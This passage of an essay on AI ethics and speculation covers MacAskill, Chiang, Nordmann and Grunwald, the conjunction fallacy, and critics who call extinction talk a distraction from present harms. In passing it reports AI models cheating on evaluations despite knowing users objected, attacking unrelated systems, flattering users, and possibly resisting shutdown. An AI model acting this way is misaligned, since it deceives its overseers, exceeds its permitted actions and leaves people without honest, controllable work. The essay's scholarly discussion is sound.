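The first three pairs of figures are MacAskill's. The last row is for someone who accepts an 80% chance of survival but thinks the future would then be nearly as good as it could be. For that person, survival offers more room for improvement. Flourishing offers more room whenever F is lower than S.

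F combines a forecast of what society will be like with a judgement of how good it would be, so two people who expect the same future can still disagree, with one choosing 10% and the other 90%. MacAskill imagines a "common-sense utopia", a society like today's without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what people now want, and suspects that it might fall far short of the best feasible future. Anyone who chooses a value for F has to decide whether he is right and, if so, what the utopia lacks. Suppose the health-service machine works well, and people live to 120 in good health but spend most of that time alone. Some people would call this a success and others a failure, and they might never learn that they disagree if they discussed only how to avoid extinction.

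The question is useful even without superintelligence, because a government can also ask it about housing policy or ordinary hospital software. One area of work MacAskill considers promising, preventing a few people from gaining too much power, would make sense even without AI. The comparison also shows how much weight someone gives to outcomes. MacAskill notes that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival, regardless of the long-run arithmetic.

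The numbers are much harder to defend than the question. MacAskill advises people to assume that they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, which makes it hard to say that some other future has a tenth of their value. It is also unclear how much anyone can do to improve flourishing, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against prioritizing it. If the same effort solved 36 times as large a share of the survival problem as of the flourishing problem, flourishing would lose its advantage in the first row. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

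### What visions of the future reveal about the present

In 2017, Elon Musk gave the example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asks why so many technologists find this plausible. He suggests that they are used to their own companies behaving this way. Like the strawberry AI, a technology start-up wants to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

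Most adults can step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The strawberry machine doesn't do this, and according to Chiang, neither do corporations. Their managers presumably could, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. Both also lack external control. People who predict an AI catastrophe assume nobody will be able to switch the machine off, and governments had left the internet almost entirely unregulated. Chiang's examples include Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang suspects that people discuss how to make AI friendly because it is more fun to think about than industry regulation.

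Chiang thinks the doomsayers are probably sincere but doubts that the threat is real, so his essay draws a lesson from a scenario he rejects. METR's later findings fit his comparison between AI and firms well. The models showed awareness that users did not want them to cheat, much as a manager can recognise the harm a firm does, but in both cases the rewards favour doing it anyway.

Armin Grunwald, a physicist and philosopher who heads the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment, makes a more general case for studying visions of the future this way. *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* (Grunwald, 2012) responds to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and other critics, who complained that the ethics of nanotechnology had become too speculative. Grunwald proposes that philosophers treat such speculation as exploratory philosophy rather than applied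 ethics. Whether it is responsible to put nanoparticles in food is a question for applied ethics, because regulators and companies can act on the answer. When people know much less about a technology's consequences, philosophers can give little practical advice, but they can still work out what is at stake, which concepts a later debate will need, and what ideas of human beings and society a vision contains.

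Early speculation may still affect current decisions, such as which research to fund. In the debate about stem cells, people weighed the rights of embryos against very uncertain hopes of treating serious diseases ten or fifteen years later. Much of the debate about technically enhanced humans is pure speculation, but Grunwald thinks it has helped people understand the doping that already occurs in sport and everyday life.

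On this approach, a vision is evidence about the people who find it attractive or frightening. Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, explain that the approach studies the images of the future that people construct from today's knowledge, values, fears and expectations. Nordmann, one of Grunwald's critics, also asked in his critique what we can learn about the present from such visions, and the two later wrote a chapter together on the approach for *Hermeneutics, history, and technology*.

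Grunwald insists, however, that somebody has to check how much knowledge a vision contains and which values it assumes. For the strawberry machine, such a check would show that experiments now support the claim that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but that the scenario only assumes one machine could outgrow all its rivals before anyone stopped it.

Interpretations of visions need checking too. Chiang calls the runaway machine a devil that Silicon Valley created in its own image. Since Good was a mathematician and Bostrom is a philosopher, Chiang's theory better explains why technology executives found the scenario convincing than where it came from. Researchers could test that explanation by comparing executives with people in other professions. If companies full of capable people can pursue a bad target for years, that is some evidence that a capable machine could too, so the machine's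 resemblance to corporations doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

### Could existing systems teach the same lessons?

One objection is that people could learn all this more directly by studying existing AI systems, the companies that build them and the supply chains behind them. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) shows how far this approach can go without a superintelligence scenario, although it quotes Chiang's later remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". In its example, the same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors, depending on the incentives.

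Schneier and Sanders conclude that companies should pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, and that governments should tax their profits adequately and enforce competition law. They also describe an existing alternative, Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data using public computers and hydropower.

The objection largely succeeds against Chiang's example. People could learn about Uber's loans by looking at Uber, and the strawberry machine added only a memorable comparison. Thinking about the machine would never have revealed who pays for a data centre's electricity or whether publishers agreed to the use of their articles. But studying companies' products and accounts would not explain why technologists have the fears they do, and the evidence for that, as Grunwald argues, is the visions themselves.

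For badly specified goals, the objection had become stronger by 2026, when researchers could learn far more from testing models than from reading Bostrom. Developers would probably have discovered that models cheat without any scenario, because cheating makes their test results unreliable. Schneier and Sanders describe a related problem that anyone can observe. Current chatbots flatter their users because developers train them to please people rather than serve their interests.

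In 2014, however, no such models existed to test. The scenario gave researchers a reason to prepare tests before the behaviour appeared in widely used products. This was especially true of shutdown tests, because nobody watching an ordinary scheduling program would think to ask whether it might resist being switched off. A scenario can also cover situations too dangerous to create for a test, such as a hospital system that nobody can stop.

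Studying the mechanism separately from the companies also helps in choosing a remedy. Public ownership might remove the commercial reason to train a chatbot to flatter its users, but it would not prevent specification gaming if the public body used the same training methods.

The objection is weaker against MacAskill's comparison, although existing institutions do make people choose between values. Health economists, for example, ask people how many years of life they would give up to spend the remaining years in good health. People can answer such questions more reliably than they can choose a value for F, because they have some idea of what illness is like. But the questions compare conditions that already exist, and nobody can learn from an existing hospital or company how much better the future could be than anything people have known. A scenario is harder to replace here, but also more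 likely to mislead, because no experiment can correct the 10% as METR's tests corrected the genie story.

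## Does speculating about an unlikely future mislead ethical judgment?

Alfred Nordmann, the philosopher whom Grunwald was answering, thinks that speculating about an unlikely future often misleads ethical judgment. By the mid-2000s, enthusiasts for nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) were predicting immortality, machines that read minds and almost limitless manufacturing, and ethicists were debating whether to welcome all this. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises both sides for speculative ethics, meaning moral debate about technologies that nobody has shown to be feasible. He objects to debates about technologies that would remove human limits altogether, but not to debates about spectacles, Viagra or cosmetic surgery, which already exist and leave people as limited as before.

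Nordmann argues that speculation makes improbable futures look certain, that it wastes scarce ethical concern, and that some of its questions make no sense. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Nordmann argues that some sentences about the future turn a possibility into a certainty. They begin with a possible technology and end with something we must do now. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". Life extension is his clearest example. He considers it perfectly legitimate to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring about immortality within a relevant period is already complicit in murder. Nordmann doesn't quote anybody who goes quite that far, but he quotes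 Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

The foreshortened argument omits the chance that the research will work. In the rule for when attention is worthwhile, it includes L, the size of the loss, but not r, the share of the loss that the effort would prevent. Warnings about a future technology can similarly omit p, the probability of the danger.

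Nordmann contrasts this with a flood forecast, in deliberately drastic wording: if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be submerged within a few decades. The grammar is the same, but people responded by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it, and nobody developed an ethics for life under water. People could investigate these questions in the present, and the forecast didn't depend on any scientific breakthrough.

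Pointing to a trend is not enough, though, because people can extend it in different ways. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices handled 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute about four years later. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might allow them to match natural speech by 2020. Patients would have reached about 22 letters a minute by then if the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, or about 180,000 if it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years. People speak at several hundred letters a minute, so neither calculation supports the workshop's date.

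Another of Nordmann's examples is a 2006 argument by Bostrom about AI. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that it was therefore important to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann objects that Bostrom treats a lack of certainty as a reason to take the possibility seriously, much as creationists demand equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

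The comparison is unfair in one respect. Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility, which requires much less evidence than believing it, and on Price's view of the burden of proof, high stakes reduce the evidence needed even further. The possibility has also become far more credible. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, nine years before the end of Bostrom's 50-year period. Nordmann was right that the passage gave no evidence for this, but human-level AI was a poor example of an implausible future.

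### What imagining an event does to its perceived probability

Nordmann's argument implies that people who dwell on a technology's consequences lose sight of how unlikely the technology is. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested a simpler version of this claim. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter's victory thought it likelier than those who imagined Ford's. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. Students who also had to explain the imagined event answered no differently from those who only imagined it, which suggests that imagining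 it was enough.

Both candidates had a realistic chance of winning in 1976, so the finding about the election may not apply to remote dangers. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about less likely events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. Students made the same mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. They gave the flood a probability of 2.2% on its own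 and 3.1% when it was described as caused by an earthquake in California.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post about these experiments, invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. The health-service scenario from earlier sections has several, such as the managers' reliance on the machine and the loss of any means to switch it off. Each detail makes the story easier to follow but the whole sequence less probable.

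A more charitable interpretation is that the forecasters learned something from the detailed scenario. The mention of Poland may have made them think of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked, in which case the other group's estimate was too low. The experiment can't rule this out, because each forecaster saw only one version.

In a stronger test, the same students estimated both what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, although it is part of the first. When another group was asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Readers of a long scenario could likewise estimate the likelihood of each step before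 judging the whole.

The conjunction fallacy doesn't occur in every case. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*, repeated a later experiment with 1,032 people, using descriptions of two fictional characters, Linda and James. The fallacy appeared for Linda but not for James, whose result is recorded in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a database of replications. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found that paying for correct answers raised the odds of a correct answer by 40%, a small effect, so carelessness explains only a little of the fallacy.

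Personal stories may also make risks feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite security. In both experiments, the risks felt closer to these people than to others who had read an expert's account of the same topic, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. A risk can feel close without seeming probable, so this result supports Nordmann only indirectly.

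The nearest thing to a test with superintelligence is a survey taken before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's title has the grammatical form that Nordmann warns about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have been carried away by a vivid story, or they may have heard good arguments for the first time. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Nate Soares, one of the paper's two authors, also co-wrote the book.

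The survey asked about the risk from unimpeded AI development, so the median answer of 70% after the event was conditional. Quoting it as the chance that AI will destroy humanity leaves out that condition. The book keeps the condition, since it aims to persuade people not to build the machine. Nordmann's complaint applies better to writers who treat a new technology as something people can prepare for but not prevent.

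### Scarce concern and Roache's reply

Nordmann argues that speculating about incredible futures wastes ethical concern, which is scarce, and leads ethicists to neglect what is already happening. While they debated machines controlled by thought, surgeons were using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression when switched on. The treatment can also alter a patient's mood and even personality, but it attracted much less debate.

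In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) apply this argument to a book on nanotechnology whose editors had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. They reply that the people raising such concerns could have worked on something else. For example, remote monitoring was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals, but few ethicists were studying it. Nordmann and Rip also warn that fear of the most futuristic visions can spread to ordinary research.

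The philosopher Rebecca Roache had replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, ethicists and scientists should focus on maximising what is most valuable, which need not mean working on current problems or the most likely future ones. She pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

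Roache answers the argument about scarcity well. If concern is scarce, ethicists should direct it where it does the most good, which may not be at a current problem, since a current problem can be trivial or impossible to solve. But she deliberately sets aside Nordmann's other two arguments. She says that neither is a compelling case against speculation by itself, and she doubts that the problem of unintelligible questions exists at all.

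Setting aside the argument about probability weakens her reply, because nobody can work out what would be most valuable without estimating probabilities. Suppose the sceptics' figure of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe is correct, and a detailed story raises someone's estimate to about 0.4%, multiplying it by 3.4, roughly the factor by which the two groups of forecasters differed. That is above the 0.25% at which the $1 billion programme discussed earlier would save as many lives as bed nets, so this person would wrongly choose the programme. Someone who already had good reason to believe in a 20% risk would choose it with or without the story. Speculation is therefore not a red herring for people whose estimates are near the threshold, where the bias matters most.

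In the later discussion paper *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann also answers Roache's claim that thought experiments are speculative ethics. He replies that people who use them know they are only asking "what if", but he objects to using such imagined cases to prepare for their supposed effects. He had already accepted in *If and Then* that philosophers can learn from evil demons and brains in vats as long as they don't believe in them. His objection therefore doesn't apply to most of the lessons in the previous section, such as using the strawberry machine to think about corporations.

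The later paper also gives fracking as an example of what people can miss when they anticipate the future in the wrong way. Fracking was not a new idea, but according to Nordmann it surprised policy makers because they expected the latest scientific developments to determine the future energy supply.

### Judging people unlike ourselves

Nordmann's remaining argument is that some questions about radically changed human beings are unintelligible. We can easily imagine playing the piano like Glenn Gould because we know how people get better at the piano. But Nordmann says there is no vantage point from which to tell whether humanity would be better if more people were like Mahatma Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis and Kings would start fighting one another. Enthusiasts avoid having to explain what would make the whole person better by treating a person as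 a set of separate functions and asking for more of each, such as a longer life or a faster memory.

New technologies also change people's values. Judging a future society by our own standards is paternalistic towards people who may have good reasons to disagree, but if we refuse to judge it, we have no ethical advice to give.

In the later paper, Nordmann distinguishes preparing for events in the world as we know it from anticipating a different world. Firefighters do the first when they train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, as do engineers when they prepare for rising seas. Mind-reading technology would require several breakthroughs and would arrive in a society that we can't describe, so Nordmann considers it incoherent to anticipate how it would affect privacy.

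This argument is weak against warnings of extinction. Someone who fears that a machine will kill everyone doesn't need to know what people will value in 2100, because killing everyone is wrong by present values. The argument is much stronger against attempts to judge how good the far future could be, such as MacAskill's comparison of survival with flourishing.

The line between the known world and speculation is also hard to draw, because a single scenario can raise questions about both. Hospitals already lose access to their computers, so rehearsing a shutdown of the health-service machine resembles the firefighters' training. Asking whether people should let such a machine govern them for ever is closer to the mind-reading case.

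In *Responsibility through Anticipation*, Urueña (2022) argues that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Some people try to predict the future or plan strategically for it, but others explore several possible futures or examine the assumptions behind existing visions. Urueña agrees that anticipation causes the problems Nordmann describes when people treat it as knowledge of the future. He therefore recommends anticipation that brings in a wider range of people to question whether an imagined future is plausible or desirable.

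### Checking the promises

Since 2009 several ethicists have looked for a middle way between accepting technological expectations and refusing to discuss them. Nordmann and Rip proposed "reality checks". For instance, promoters of nanomedicine promised much better diagnosis, and ethicists worried about patients who would learn that they had untreatable diseases. Nordmann and Rip thought the ethicists should first have asked whether the new measurements had a known causal link to any disease, because without one the measurements would not improve diagnosis and the problem would not arise.

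Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree that ethicists shouldn't take promises for granted, but point out that nobody can yet check a statement about the future against reality. They suggest examining separately whether a technology will work, whether people will use it as its designers intend, and whether it would be desirable. Their example is a chip that Dutch researchers were developing to let men test their fertility at home.

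Lucivero and colleagues advise ethicists to visit laboratories to find out whether a technology will work, because scientists who need funding and public support tend not to mention their doubts publicly. The chip's developers expected it to be more accurate than other preliminary tests, but not accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests or to give a usable result from one measurement. They also advise ethicists to go through each step of the chip's use with doctors and patients, including how a man gets it, how often he repeats the test and what the gynaecologist does with the result. An engineer may find the device desirable for its accuracy, a doctor for control over the result and a patient for its portability.

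Lucivero and colleagues conclude that claims about whether a technology will work are often too speculative, but that claims about whether it is desirable are usually not speculative enough. Developers promise health, safety and privacy as though people will always understand these values as they do now, but technology can change moral views. The contraceptive pill, for example, weakened the link between sex and procreation, which had been one of the main grounds for condemning homosexuality.

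The same checks can improve the health-service scenario. Engineers could test whether current systems misread an order to keep people "safe and happy". Hospital managers could say whether they would ever give up the ability to switch such a machine off, and what might pressure them to. Armstrong's concrete coffins make the question of desirability look easier than it is, because everyone rejects them. A better test case might be a population that has taken mild sedatives for twenty years and now prefers them.

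These methods don't provide a rule for deciding which scenarios to discuss. Lucivero and colleagues report that Grunwald called the term "reality check" misleading but accepted that ethicists need criteria for telling mere speculation from more plausible futures. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020) is a later attempt to find such criteria. For superintelligence, visits to laboratories would help less than they did with the fertility chip, because even well-informed people disagree widely about the danger. But the checks could show which step of a scenario these people disagree about.

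### Machines and the criminal law

One useful test is the claim, which Nordmann criticised in 2007, that if machines acted more and more on their own, we would need to adjust our criminal codes to hold them responsible. Nordmann attributed the proposal to the futurologist Ian Pearson "and many others".

By 2026 the first half had largely come true. People routinely gave AI agents long tasks and let them choose the steps. Some of the models that cheated in the AI Security Institute's tests attacked unrelated systems. A person who did this outside a test could face prosecution, so it matters who is responsible when an AI agent does it.

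The second half was right that criminal law would have to change, but one prominent change doesn't hold machines responsible. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. A company takes on responsibility for how the car drives, and companies commit an offence if they withhold or falsify important safety information. Holding companies responsible fits existing law more easily than holding machines guilty would, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind and it is unclear how a court could punish a driving program.

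Nordmann was therefore too confident about which futures were incredible. He listed machine agency alongside endless life and mind-reading, but legislators had to deal with machine agency within twenty years. This supports Roache's claim that a ban on speculation would deprive people of guidance they may later need.

It doesn't refute his argument about conditionals, because a guess can come true even if nobody had good grounds for it at the time. This example also stands out because it came true. The same list included indefinite life extension, which has not been achieved, and molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, a period that begins only in 2027.

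Whether early debate would have helped depends on what people had discussed. A debate in 2007 about how to punish a robot would have been of little use to the legislators who wrote the 2024 Act. They would have gained more from a debate about who should be held responsible for a machine's actions. People could have had that debate without imagining the future, because computer programs were already trading shares in 2007 without a person approving each deal.

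## What is the argument that such speculation distracts from present harms?

Nordmann thought that ethicists who speculate about incredible futures neglect what is already happening. Critics who make the distraction argument have a similar complaint about public discussion of existential risk. Nordmann cared mostly about what ethicists study, but these critics also care about what journalists report, what legislators regulate and which companies profit.

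### From courtrooms to data centres

Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early version of this argument in *Nature* in October 2016, the week the White House published a report on the future of AI. They had helped organise the workshops behind that report, and they argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms.

One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It did well in most cases, but it told doctors to send people with asthma home, even though asthma put them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who required further care, and the program had learned from those records. Judges used software to estimate the risk of reoffending, and black defendants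 were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged by mistake. An algorithm in Chicago identified people likely to be involved in a shooting, which made the police more likely to target them but didn't reduce crime.

Crawford and Calo called thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and objected that the popular ones framed moral questions too narrowly. Asking whom a driverless car should hit, for example, doesn't help a government choose between investing in such cars and in public transport. They wanted researchers to study how an AI system affects everyone involved, and funders to pay for this work.

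The argument became more hostile in 2023, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called a serious failure of judgement. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial complained mainly that doomsday stories encourage nations to race one another, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that these stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

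Alex Hanna, who studies the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accusing corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The real harms they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and the repetitive and often traumatic work of labelling data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* added environmental damage, with an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

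Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason, and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give a random answer to any question. This claim is harder to defend now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Most of the harms they list don't depend on the claim, though. A more capable system can make more convincing deepfakes and replace more workers.

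The argument was still current in May 2026, when Bender told the BBC that AI companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers, as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. It returned to the headlines in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that philosophers and scientists had issued such warnings for years, and suggests that Coxon's may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI.

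Within days, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum had begun to oppose data centres and AI in classrooms. On September 29, President Trump and AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru told the news programme Democracy Now! (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026) that companies were marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

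War was much more prominent among the harms that critics named in 2026. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic retells a CNN report about a US military analyst who used a chatbot to write about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to support a boarding operation before officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic also blames AI for some of the decisions behind an American attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Officers had cut the time spent choosing targets from hours to a few minutes, assuming that the AI tool Maven would catch any errors.

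Marcetic's other main concern is education. He argues that the 95% of college students who now use AI for assignments learn less as a result. So the emphasis moved from decisions about individuals in 2016, such as who gets bail or a loan, to generated content and labour in 2023, and then to war, schools and data centres in 2026. Some of these harms were familiar but had reached more people, such as water use, which one essay mentioned in a single line in 2023 and which drew mass protests in 2026.

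### Four versions of the argument

Critics who call superintelligence scenarios a distraction often make the factual claim that attention to the scenarios crowds out attention to present harms. They also judge that the lost attention would have done more good there. Critics give different explanations of how the scenarios do damage, and each explanation needs its own evidence.

| Version | What the scenarios must cause | What must be true of a world without them |
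|---|---|---|
| Attention is limited | Journalists, researchers or legislators spend less time on present harms | They would have spent that time on present harms, and not on some other subject |
| Companies gain | Investors pay more, or regulators demand less | Companies would have raised less money or faced stricter rules |
| A narrow group dominates | Executives and AI researchers displace other speakers | People whom AI systems affect would have had more influence |
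| Policy targets systems that do not exist | Legislators write rules for future machines in place of rules for current ones | Legislators would have passed stronger rules on current systems |

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) clearly states the limited-attention version, warning that catastrophe "sells too well" and makes misinformation or loss of privacy look trivial by comparison. This is plausible but surprisingly hard to test. For example, a parliamentary committee might hold 10 hearings on AI in one year, all about present harms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it might hold 20 the next year, 12 about present harms and 8 about extinction. The share of hearings about present harms would have fallen from 100% to 60%, but their number would have risen by two.

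We can't tell from either figure whether the warning distracted the committee, because AI products also spread during the year. If their spread alone would have led to 15 hearings on present harms, the warning displaced three. If the committee would otherwise have stayed at 10, the warning added two. A critic therefore has to estimate what the committee would have done without the warning, and so does anyone who replies that attention to present harms has grown.

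Those who say that companies gain from such speculation must explain why an industry would announce that its product might kill everyone. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour answers with the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A machine powerful enough to destroy humanity sounds worth an enormous investment. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, claims that a decade of warnings has on balance made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that investors add billions each time somebody predicts extinction.

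To support this, Marcus would have to show that the warnings, and not the new products companies release in the same months, attract investment. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell in September 2026, during the latest round of warnings. This is a reason to doubt that warnings always attract money, though a few days of falling prices prove little about ten years of private investment.

Gebru's account is even harder to test. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she told the podcast host Gil Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking more about catastrophe because they wanted defence contracts and were about to sell shares to the public. She also said they were now using the same talk as an excuse not to sell shares. If her account can explain both a share sale and the lack of one, neither outcome is evidence for it, though companies can use the same story for two purposes.

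This version of the argument does not require anyone to be lying. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Lennard thinks speculating about the executives' beliefs is largely a waste of time. They are right to separate motive from effect, since a warning's sincerity does not determine whether it raises or lowers a company's value.

Motives are also an unreliable guide because people in the AI industry make the distraction argument too. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, dismissed fears of human extinction as a distraction in Fortune's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction*. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, called the notion of imminent general intelligence "a distraction", as Obsolete's *The Doomers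 Feel Undeterred* reports. A company that sells current models has a financial interest in keeping people calm about future ones, so if such an interest is enough to discredit a warning, it discredits these reassurances as well.

The narrow-group version of the argument could be true even if the warnings cost companies money. Ball complains that the industry has set the terms of debate, and that journalists assume the people who build a technology must understand its dangers best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the interviewer's only response was "Wow. Oh my god." Gebru interprets such warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

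If nobody talked about extinction, other people probably wouldn't have much more influence in government, because executives of very large companies would still meet presidents to discuss jobs, chips and competition with China. An effect on news coverage is easier to believe. A producer preparing an item about wrongful arrests has reason to invite a defence lawyer or the person the police arrested, but for an item about extinction will look for someone who builds AI.

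To support the claim about policy, critics need to find a law or agreement that would have been tougher on current systems without such speculation. Gebru's complaint concerns liability, so it would be good evidence if negotiators had dropped a clause making companies pay for damage in return for promises about future models. The White House standards were voluntary, as Gebru's account would predict, but a government that wanted friendly relations with a valuable industry might have asked for nothing more anyway.

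The border between existing and imaginary systems has also moved since 2023. When Hanna and Bender wrote, a rule about machines that evade their overseers would have looked like science fiction to many legislators. Current models have since cheated in the AI Security Institute's tests, so a rule requiring companies to test for such behaviour would apply to products already on sale.

### The argument in premises, and the replies

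Swoboda and colleagues published a preprint in January 2025, later an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, in which they turn the critics' remarks into a formal argument and then try to refute it. They don't attribute the whole argument to any one critic. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
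   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so Swoboda and colleagues dispute the premises. They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They add that more investment could also fund work on current problems.

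ChatGPT surely explains much of the increase, but the scenarios played a part in its creation. Seymour points out that in 2015, fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. If that fear helped create the company, it also contributed to the investment boom that followed. Nobody knows how large that contribution was, since another laboratory might have released a similar chatbot soon afterwards.

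In reply to the concern that executives dominate the debate, Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement. They add that executives have long dominated policy debates in many fields, typically by playing down risks, as in the tobacco and energy industries. They think talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulation now. The signatures are weak evidence, because they show who agreed with a sentence, not whom ministers later consulted. The comparison with tobacco is more useful. It supports the view that executives owe their influence to money rather than to superintelligence scenarios, but it also makes AI executives look unusual for emphasising the risks of their own products. Criti-hype and sincere fear are two possible explanations.

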